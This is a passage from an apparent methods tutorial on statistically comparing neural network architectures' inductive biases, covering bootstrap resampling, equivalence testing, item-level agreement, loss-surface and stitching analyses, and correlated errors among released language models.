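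A t-test on the run scores is enough for a claim about one fixed test, but most claims about a shape preference are meant to cover items outside the test. One architecture might happen to favour shape on the particular items the experimenter chose. More runs don't reduce this error, and the spread of the run scores doesn't measure it. To generalise to new runs and new items, the experimenter has to treat both the runs and the test items as samples.

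### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a result by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. To compare two architectures, the procedure is:

1. For each architecture, draw as many runs as it has, with replacement. From three runs, a draw might give run 2, run 2 and run 3, so run 2 counts twice and run 1 is left out.
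2. Draw as many items as the test has, also with replacement, and use the same items for both architectures.
3. Calculate each architecture's average score over the drawn runs and items, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

The middle 95% of the recalculated differences forms a 95% interval. The p-value is the share of differences whose sign is opposite to the predicted one. This p-value is one-sided, so an experimenter who did not predict which architecture would score higher should double it.

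If each pretrained network has several fine-tuned copies, the procedure draws pretrained networks and averages over all the copies of each. If items come in groups, such as one object on five backgrounds, it should draw whole groups.

Statisticians had used similar methods before. Owen's version, in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), arranges the data in a grid, draws rows and columns independently, and keeps the cells where they cross. Here each row would be an item and each column a run. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method, including these, gives the correct variance for data with two crossed sources of randomness.

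### Fixed-baseline, paired and unpaired designs

Sellam and colleagues distinguish three designs, which differ in how the bootstrap draws runs.

| Design | Example | What the bootstrap draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 25 new BERTs against the one original BERT | New BERTs, and items |
| Paired | The same BERTs before and after extra training | Pairs that share a pretrained network, and items |
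| Unpaired | BERTs against a separately trained set of networks | Runs from each set independently, and items |

The fixed-baseline design is for cases where only one copy of a model exists. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the new BERTs scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than the original (95% interval). This result applies only to that one released copy, because we can't tell from a single network how much other runs of the original procedure would vary.

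In a paired design, each run in one group has a natural partner in the other. If a pretrained network has an unusually high score both before and after an intervention, subtracting one score from the other removes most of what is unusual about that network. The differences then vary less than the scores, so the comparison needs fewer runs.

Comparing two architectures usually requires the unpaired design, because they can't start from the same pretrained weights. Giving both the same seed seldom solves this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that one seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes. A comparison of two training methods in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* also suggests that a shared seed may have little effect. Image scores from runs of different methods correlated at 0.878 with a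 shared seed and 0.876 without one.

Runs of two different architectures can sometimes be paired. Two networks that differ only in their activation function can have identical starting weights. Reveron-Fonseca used the same 30 seeds for an LSTM and a simpler network without memory, and each seed gave both agents the training maps in the same order. Pairing is reasonable in such cases, and loses little precision if it doesn't help. With ten runs of each architecture and no correlation between partners, the paired 95% interval is on average only about 8% wider than the unpaired one. But the experimenter should decide whether to pair before seeing the results, and not pick whichever analysis gives the smaller p-value.

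### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

The 25 BERTs, known as the MultiBERTs, let researchers test how much pretraining contributes to differences between runs, which the 100 fine-tuned copies of one BERT could not show. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times on the same task. On HANS items that contradict the overlap rule, accuracy ranged over nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

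Their main example is coreference, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. They trained small classifiers on top of each BERT and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the gender the system tends to favour for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in the United States. A score of zero means the system's choices do not follow the real gender balance.

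The bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 after averaging over five classifiers per BERT. Differences between the classifiers alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each BERT for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The new scores ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range. But most of the networks scored lower than they had before the extra training. The paired Multi-Bootstrap, which compares each network with its earlier version, gave an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

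They also trained 25 BERTs from scratch on the altered text to see if this reduced the bias further. These networks did not correspond one-to-one with the others, so the comparison was unpaired. Their average score was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the BERTs with extra training.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value | What the p-value concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 | New runs, tested on the same 60 occupations |
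| Occupations only | 0.053 | The same networks, tested on new occupations |
| Both | 0.132 | New runs, tested on new occupations |

The evidence for a further reduction looks strong when the occupations are held fixed. But a few occupations could account for much of it, and the result is no longer significant when the bootstrap also resamples the occupations.

The table also shows that a follow-up study would gain more from adding occupations than from training more BERTs, and adding occupations would cost much less than pretraining. More BERTs would reduce only the uncertainty from seeds. Even with unlimited runs, the p-value would probably stay near 0.05 if the average scores did not change, because the 60 occupations would still be a small sample.

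### Tests with very few runs

The Multi-Bootstrap needs enough runs. With only two, half of all draws contain the same run twice, and the method underestimates how much runs vary. In the simulations in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, a similar bootstrap with two runs per method produced 95% intervals that contained the true difference only 84% of the time when runs varied strongly. With five to eight runs the figure was 94% to 95%, although it was only 90% with five runs in a less favourable setting. The bootstrap was also too cautious when noise specific to each run and item was the main source of variation, with intervals that contained the true difference 98% to 100% of the time.

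The paper bases its decisions on Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variance. The test uses one score per run, and its result applies to the items used to score the runs.

Rank tests avoid the t-test's assumption that averages are roughly normally distributed, but they can't give a small p-value with very few runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three runs each. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked runs into two groups of three, and only two of them put the top three runs in one group, so a rank test's two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10. Welch's t-test on the same runs gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008. With four runs each, the lowest possible p-value for the rank test is 0.029.

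### A non-significant difference is not agreement

A non-significant difference between two architectures does not show that they share a preference. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one.

Sellam and colleagues compared MultiBERTs pretrained for one and two million steps, using five seeds. Longer pretraining raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MNLI (p < 0.001) and by 1.1 points on RTE (p = 0.14), which has 277 questions of a similar kind. The larger gain was not significant because RTE scores vary so much between runs.

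A claim that two architectures agree needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

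Whether two architectures count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compares ten pairs of routing designs by their prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, five pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. Someone who chose the margin after seeing the intervals could have reported either result.

*Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, mentions standard benchmarks for small, medium and large effects that can serve as margins. Preference scores are already in understandable units, so a margin with a practical meaning is better. For example, in experiments by Hermann and colleagues, changing from random to centre crops raised the shape scores of four image networks by 4.6 to 9.3 points. With a margin of five points, two architectures would count as equivalent if their scores differed by no more than about the smallest of these increases.

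Showing equivalence often takes many more runs than researchers train. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* includes a case that compares two methods with two runs each, using a score from 0 to 1 and an equivalence margin of 0.01. The observed difference was 0.0056, but its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, beyond the margin in both directions. With that much variation, two identical methods would have passed the test about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would have required 12 runs each.

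The same paper compares small image networks that use GELU activations with ones that use tanh. A test on ten pairs of runs showed that their average accuracies were equivalent within one percentage point (p = 0.021). But when the researchers repeated the test on every possible set of five of those pairs, fewer than one set in ten gave that result.

### Ten runs of each architecture

Suppose ten transformers have an average preference score for shape of 0.70, ten convolutional networks have an average of 0.66, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.05 in both groups. Before training, the experimenter set a margin of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is

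√(0.05²/10 + 0.05²/10) = 0.022

A t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom gives these intervals for the difference of 0.04:

| Interval | Calculation | Result | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.04 ± 2.10 × 0.022 | −0.007 to 0.087 | Testing for a difference |
| 90% | 0.04 ± 1.73 × 0.022 | 0.001 to 0.079 | Testing for equivalence |

The 95% interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show a difference at the 5% level (p = 0.09). The 90% interval extends beyond the equivalence margin of 0.05, so the experiment doesn't show equivalence either (p = 0.33). The 90% interval excludes zero, but this doesn't make the difference significant, because a two-sided test at the 5% level uses the 95% interval.

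Ten runs of each architecture were too few to reliably show either a difference or equivalence. The experiment would have had only about a 40% chance of showing equivalence even if the architectures had exactly the same average preference, and about the same chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04.

The number of runs needed depends on the true difference, which the experimenter doesn't know. If there is none, the number of runs per architecture for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is approximately

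n = 17.1 × (standard deviation / margin)²

In this example the standard deviation equals the margin, so the formula gives 17.1 runs, or 18 after correcting for the use of a t-distribution. Halving the margin to 0.025 would raise the number to about 70. The next table gives the number of runs per architecture needed for an 80% chance of each result, with a margin of 0.05.

| True difference | To detect a difference | To show equivalence |
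|---|---|---|
| 0 | No difference to detect | 18 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.04 | 26 | 310 |
| 0.06 | 12 | Not equivalent |

Twenty-six runs of each architecture would be a sensible choice, giving an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04 and a 94% chance of showing equivalence if there were no difference. If the true difference is 0.04, showing that it is smaller than 0.05 takes about 310 runs of each, because the two values are only 0.01 apart. The 90% interval would then be about 0.033 to 0.047, so the architectures would be both significantly different and equivalent within the 0.05 margin. The difference would be real but too small to matter by the experimenter's own standard.

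These numbers depend on the standard deviation of 0.05, which is an estimate. If run scores are roughly normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be between 0.038 and 0.074, and the number of runs needed in the first row could be between 11 and 39 instead of 18. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* examined this problem using a public collection of 1,000 runs. Planning from a pilot of five runs per group gave a 66% chance of showing equivalence when the target was 80%. Using the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence range for the variance raised the chance to 80%, but increased the average total from 34 runs to 50. In the ten-run example, the same precaution would raise the number from 18 to 25.

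The simplest approach is to treat the first ten runs as a pilot, then do a new set of runs whose size is fixed in advance. If the experimenter instead adds runs until one of the intervals is conclusive, the usual error rates no longer apply. The calculation treats the diagnostic items as fixed, so a claim about new items needs a wider interval, for example from the Multi-Bootstrap, and may need more items as well as more runs.

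### Runs that fall into two groups

An equivalence test compares only averages, which can mislead when some runs follow one rule and the rest follow another. For example, every run of one architecture might score near 70% for the hierarchical rule, while seven in ten runs of another score 100% and the rest score zero. Both architectures would average about 70%, so with enough runs they would pass the test as equivalent.

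A small number of runs can also exaggerate a difference. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* points out that a single run, or the average of a few, will probably be close to the most common result. If 45% of one architecture's runs and 55% of another's follow the hierarchical rule, the most common result is zero for the first and 100% for the second, although the shares differ by only ten points.

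It is better to compare the share of runs that follow each rule and, separately, how consistently they follow it, but comparing shares takes many runs. If seven of ten transformers and four of ten LSTMs follow the hierarchical rule, Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, gives p = 0.37. Nine against three out of ten would be significant (p = 0.02), but nine against four would not quite be (p = 0.057). An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true shares of 70% and 40% takes more than 40 runs of each architecture. Showing that two architectures with true shares of 70% differ by less than 20 percentage points takes about 90 runs of each.

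This approach works only if the runs really form separate groups. Reveron-Fonseca shows that imposing a yes-or-no verdict on the agents can make differences harder to detect. An agent counted as having learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks. Re-evaluating the same weights often changed the verdict, and this noise accounted for 76% of the variance between seeds. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two kinds of agent would take about 100 paired seeds with the verdict, but only about ten with the final success rate.

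If the groups are unclear, the experimenter can compare the whole distribution of run scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between the architectures in the share of runs below any given score. In the example where both architectures average 70%, if each has ten runs, all ten runs of the first are below 80% but only three of the second are. This gap of 0.7 is significant (p = 0.01) even though the averages are the same.

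With very large samples, the test has the opposite problem and detects trivial differences. Banerjee and colleagues ran into this when comparing the distributions of raw outputs from small image networks. They checked how many networks' outputs they had to average to match a reference distribution built from 800 other networks. They needed about 100 networks under the ordinary test, but only 30 when they allowed the test to disregard up to 5% of the outputs. This allowance works like the margin in an equivalence test, and the experimenter should also choose it before seeing the results.

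## Whether models with the same score follow the same rule

An equivalence test can show that two architectures choose shape equally often, but not that they choose it on the same items. Suppose both choose shape on 70% of a set of conflict images. One might classify animals by shape and vehicles by texture, while the other classifies large objects by shape and small ones by texture. On a new set containing only vehicles, the two could score very differently. To find out whether equal scores come from a shared bias, an experimenter has to compare the answers item by item.

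### Agreement beyond chance

Two networks that each choose shape 70% of the time will often agree even if their choices are unrelated. By chance, both choose shape on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and neither does on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58%. Agreement beyond chance corrects for this:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 1 if the networks always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare people's answers to questionnaires. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied it to image networks and people under the name "error consistency", counting each answer as right or wrong. To compare preferences instead of errors, an experimenter can count each answer as shape or not shape.

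The table shows two imaginary pairs of networks tested on 100 items. All four networks choose shape on 70 of them.

| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose shape | 61 | 50 |
| Only the first chooses shape | 9 | 20 |
| Only the second chooses shape | 9 | 20 |
| Neither chooses shape | 21 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.24 / 0.42 = 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.42 = 0.05 |

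The networks in pair X choose shape on mostly the same items. The networks in pair Y agree hardly more than two unrelated networks would, although comparing scores would not reveal this difference between the pairs.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret agreement beyond chance as the share of answers the second network would have to copy from the first if it gave the rest independently, with the same overall share of shape answers. In pair X, copying 57% of the answers and agreeing by chance on 58% of the others gives 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.58 = 0.82, the observed agreement.

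Counting answers only as shape or not shape hides the disagreement when one network names the texture and the other names a third category. The same formula works with all three kinds of answer if the expected agreement includes the chance of a match on each kind.

### High, low and unequal scores

The measure becomes unstable when scores are close to 0 or 1, because it then depends on very few items. Suppose two networks each choose shape on 99 of 100 items. Their agreement beyond chance is 1 if the exception is the same item for both, but −0.01 if it is a different item for each.

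If only one network chooses shape on every item, the formula gives 0, however often the two agree. If both do, it gives zero divided by zero, even though they agree on every item. This would happen with the convolutional runs that all followed the linear rule perfectly on the original strings of a's and b's. For such runs, the experimenter should report plain agreement.

Agreement beyond chance also has a lower maximum when two networks have different scores. If one network chooses shape on 70% of the items and another on 90%, the maximum is 0.41. They reach it when the second network chooses shape on all the items where the first does, and on another 20% of the items. Two such networks may respond to the same features of the pictures and differ only in how much evidence of shape they need. A low value between networks with different scores may therefore reflect little more than the difference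 in scores.

The estimate is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a 95% interval around a true value of 0.5 was about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider for scores close to 0 or 1. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, with a maximum of 90%. In a test of preferences, the experimenter could move extreme scores towards the middle by weakening one cue in the same way for every network.

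### Runs of one architecture as a yardstick

Two runs of the same training procedure seldom have an agreement beyond chance near 1. Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed at the start by a single bit. The networks were right about 90% of the time and gave different answers on 10.6% of the pictures. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore about 0.4, or somewhat more because some of the differing answers were both wrong. Changing only the seed could produce the same value, so finding 0.4 between a transformer and a convolutional network would not be enough to show that they had learned different rules.

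A value above zero is also weak evidence that networks share a rule. The formula assumes that under chance every item is equally likely to get a shape answer, but some pictures have a clear outline and a faint texture. Networks that work in quite different ways may all choose shape on those pictures.

It is better to compare agreement between architectures with agreement between runs of each architecture. If agreement is 0.57 among the transformers, 0.55 among the convolutional networks, and 0.56 between the two groups, architecture makes no visible difference to which items get a shape answer. If agreement between the groups is instead only 0.20, architecture makes a large difference.

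When both architectures have similar average scores, a standard correction for noisy measurements puts the comparison into one number:

similarity of item patterns ≈ agreement between A and B / √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

This ratio estimates the correlation, across items, between the share of A's runs that choose shape and the share of B's runs that do. If agreement is 0.60 and 0.50 within the architectures and 0.35 between them, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64, so the two architectures share much of their pattern, but not all. The ratio is unreliable if agreement within either architecture is close to zero.

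Ten runs of each of two architectures give 100 pairs of runs between architectures and 90 within them. These 190 pairs are not independent, because each run appears in 19 of them. To test whether agreement is lower between architectures than within them, the experimenter can randomly reassign the architecture labels among the 20 runs many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed.

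### Convolutional networks, transformers and people

The best-known results with this measure come from image networks that newer ones have replaced. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with people on the conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest value, 0.79, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Networks of the same family agreed somewhat more than networks of different families, but architecture had surprisingly little effect.

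Agreement between networks and people was much lower. On the conflict images, it averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain's visual system, also averaged 0.07 with people, while its agreement with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The paper concludes that people and convolutional networks very probably use different strategies.

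That conclusion is plausible, but the conflict images are a poor test of it with this measure, because people mostly choose the shape and these networks mostly don't. If a person named the shape on 90% of the images and a network on 20%, their agreement beyond chance could not exceed 0.05, even if their choices overlapped as much as possible. The silhouettes are a fairer test because average accuracy is closer, at 75% for people and 54% for the networks. On the silhouettes, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with people.

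A year later, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers and a ResNet with people on the conflict images. The transformers had higher shape scores than the ResNet, and the images they got right matched people's more closely. The researchers also compared the wrong answers, for example whether a car was called a truck or a dog. Across all 240 ways of mistaking one of the 16 categories for another, the ResNet's pattern of mistakes was closer to the human one.

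Tuli and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest transformer and the ResNet on pictures with distorted colours, blur and other alterations. The ResNet's shape score rose, as in the earlier experiments by Hermann and colleagues, but its agreement with people fell. A network's shape score can therefore move closer to the human score while its answers to individual pictures agree less with people's.

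Later work has weakened the evidence for the finer rankings. Klein and colleagues recalculated a comparison of 52 networks with people on distorted photographs, adding confidence intervals. People still agreed with one another more than with the networks, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. A vision transformer trained with CLIP ranked first, and many of the reported differences among the other networks were not statistically reliable.

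Newer comparisons of the two architectures give mixed results. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested recognition of objects from fragments of their outlines, and compared only networks trained on the standard version of ImageNet. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, and the difference was not significant. On a measure of how well the networks joined fragments together, convolutional networks scored 10.1% and transformers 7.8% (p = 0.016). The paper calls this difference not significant because it set its threshold at 0.01, but it would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

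In *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks estimated quantities such as position, direction and shading. The transformers were less accurate than convolutional networks, but their ordering of tasks by difficulty was closer to the human one. Agreement on the order of tasks is much coarser than agreement on individual pictures, since shading could be hard for two networks that get different pictures wrong.

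### Separate regions of the loss surface

Comparing networks' answers can't show how the networks produced them, so some researchers have compared the trained networks themselves. One method uses the loss, a measure of a network's error that training is meant to reduce. The loss depends on the network's weights, so it can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves a network downhill, and different runs may end in different valleys.

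Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such valleys among the 100 fine-tuned BERTs that differed so much on swapped sentences. For each pair of networks, they mixed the weights θ_A and θ_B in varying proportions:

θ = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

At α = 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of its values in the two networks. The researchers measured the loss on ordinary sentence pairs in steps of 0.1 between one network and the other. The two networks lie in one valley if the mixtures do about as well as they do, and a barrier separates them if the loss rises in between.

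The runs fell into two groups, with low barriers inside each group and higher ones between them. The groups also behaved differently on sentence pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

| | Larger group (88 runs) | Smaller group (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs that contradict the overlap rule | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group seems to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The larger group is more sensitive to syntax, but it still averaged well below the 50% expected from guessing. It was also more likely to treat a sentence as implying every complete clause inside it. For example, "If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" does not imply "The doctor left". This error requires some sensitivity to sentence structure, because a network has to pick out the clause.

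The link between regions and rules is weaker than the table suggests. The half-point gap in ordinary accuracy is small, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so the groups also differ in how well they learned the ordinary task. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, runs in different regions differed more clearly in ordinary performance than in performance on the diagnostic items. Juneja and colleagues accept that the rules people have listed may not be the best description of what distinguishes the groups on that task. For the sentence pairs, they point out that runs with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse on the embedded clauses, so the difference can't simply be that one group is better at everything.

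Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, however, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, formed no clear groups. The researchers also found curved paths between the two groups of BERTs along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant, so the groups are separate only along straight lines.

The BERT runs' scores on the contradicting pairs vary continuously, with no obvious cutoff, but the barriers suggest a way to divide the runs without using the diagnostic items. On the duplicate questions, runs near the centre of a group moved further into it as training continued, which suggests that longer training would not have changed their rule. But the method can't compare a transformer with a convolutional network, because mixing weights requires the weights of the two networks to correspond one to one. Even two runs of one architecture may have similar units in a different order if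 they started from different random weights.

### Where the two groups diverge

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, studied which layers of the BERTs differ. They took the ten runs with the highest accuracy on the contradicting pairs and the ten with the lowest, and used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. If the combined network still works, the late layers can use the other network's representation, which is the set of numbers its early layers compute from a sentence.

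Stitching together networks from the same group hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, wherever they were joined. Joining networks from different groups in the early layers was also harmless, but accuracy dropped markedly when more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first network. Both groups therefore seem to build up much the same information about a sentence and diverge only in about the last three of BERT's 12 layers.

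The runs that rely on overlap may have information about word order but fail to use it, since their early layers can support a network from the other group. However, all the runs began with the same pretrained weights, and a short fine-tuning may change late layers more than early ones, so separately pretrained BERTs might diverge at much earlier layers. The researchers also compared only the 20 most extreme runs and did not test whether stitching could sort the other 80.

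Unlike mixing weights, stitching can compare different architectures if the experimenter trains a small layer to connect them. Brown and colleagues did this with small language models that used either the GELU or SoLU activation function. Early SoLU layers followed by late GELU layers did worse than the reverse, which suggests that the GELU representations contain more of the information needed for the task. A single similarity score would not show this asymmetry.

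### Two ways to add on a clock

In the BERT experiments, differences inside the networks accompanied differences in behaviour. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found internal differences between networks that gave the same answers. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 at 59. This task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and if two networks get all of them right, no input can distinguish the networks by their answers.

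Many of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, and these mostly used one of two algorithms to add numbers. Earlier researchers had described the first, called the Clock. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, it turns them into angles of 300° and 90° and adds those to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The second, called the Pizza, averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

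The Pizza has a weakness. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The scores that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c reflect this:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

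The researchers identified the algorithm from the networks' raw scores. When they isolated a single circle in one network without normal attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then trained many networks with different strengths of attention. The networks mostly used the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong. The Clock requires multiplying two inputs, which attention makes easy. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock.

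Architecture therefore strongly affected the algorithm without affecting the answers. This isn't a difference in inductive bias in the sense used so far, because the networks did not prefer different generalisations. The two algorithms also don't account for all the networks. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and deeper ones did so even less often. Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained.

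### Same behaviour or same mechanism

Whether the Clock and Pizza networks have "the same bias" depends on whether the phrase refers to what networks do or how they do it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result. The two algorithms implement one decision rule with two strategies. High agreement therefore doesn't show that two networks use the same strategy. Two runs could also use the same strategy and agree no more than chance, if they are undecided on every item and their seeds settle each answer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that high agreement is necessary for a shared strategy and that zero agreement beyond chance rules one out. Low agreement is good evidence of different strategies only if runs of the same architecture agree more with each other.

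One reason to define a shared bias by behaviour is that two networks that give the same answer to every possible input have generalised in the same way. Another is that behaviour can be compared across a transformer, a convolutional network and a person, even though their internal parts do not correspond.

Whether two networks appear to share a mechanism depends on the level of description, which can be vague enough to make all networks the same or detailed enough to make every run different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out one abstract procedure, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers and the groups together single out one. Mechanistic accounts may also rely partly on behaviour. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes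 that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling step by listing one layer's outputs for all inputs, without explaining how the layer produces them.

Knowing a model's mechanism is useful because most tasks have far too many inputs to test them all. The transformers that seemed to choose the middle symbol were counting, and they passed a behavioural test because it left out the strings on which the two rules differ. Knowing the mechanism could have revealed the mistake without a better set of strings. Mechanism also matters more when the network is a model of human thought, because psychologists usually want to know how people reach an answer as well as which answer they give.

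When comparing inductive biases, it is better to define "the same rule" by behaviour than by mechanism, as long as we state the kind of items on which the networks agreed. Mechanism is most useful for finding items on which they might disagree. For instance, a network that uses the Pizza algorithm should have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers. The accuracy of a Clock network with one circle did not depend on distance in this way. The two networks had given identical answers until then, and the researchers knew which inputs to examine because they had a hypothesis about the algorithm.

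## Comparing models that were trained only once

Zhong and colleagues could train as many small transformers as they needed. But a large language model costs so much to train that its developer usually releases a model from only one training run, often without disclosing the training data. A researcher who wants to know whether two such models share a bias therefore has only one run of each.

### What one copy of each model can show

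Comparing models that were each trained only once supports claims only about those particular trained models, but that is enough for someone choosing between them. A single trained model can also refute a universal claim, such as the claim that transformers never follow the hierarchical rule.

Explaining why two models differ is much harder, because their data, training recipe, tuning effort, fine-tuning and seed all differ at once. A model behind a commercial interface may also receive instructions from its developer that users can't see. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few independent models treat differences between them as descriptions of those particular models, and generalise over test items rather than over models.

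### Models that make the same mistakes

A researcher who tests dozens of released models can't treat each one as an independent run. Most of them learned from overlapping collections of web text, some began from weights that another developer had released, and some were trained on text that other models wrote. These shared origins can leave traces in what the models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) used a method from genetics to compare models' outputs, and correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral models whose origins were public.

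*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
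| Pairs above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. The second figure doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since models with the same base architecture may also share data or even weights. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

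Outsiders also cannot always tell which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure of similarity resembles agreement beyond chance, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to every option. The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, possibly because their developers used similar instruction data.

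However, models can make the same mistakes without sharing training. The chance levels in the table assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose instead that 75% of wrong answers to a question go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the third. Two models that err independently would then agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60% of the time, which is the HELM average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributes many of these errors to options that look right. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect and make the most accurate models look most alike.

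A better test of ancestry compares related and unrelated models on the same questions, but the evidence is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 vision-language models and found that the correlation between two models' results across questions averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small language models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Their errors were strongly correlated, but models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models of different families.

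There is a similar dispute about free writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that these responses were compared with responses to unrelated requests. Even when two responses to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of the similarity.

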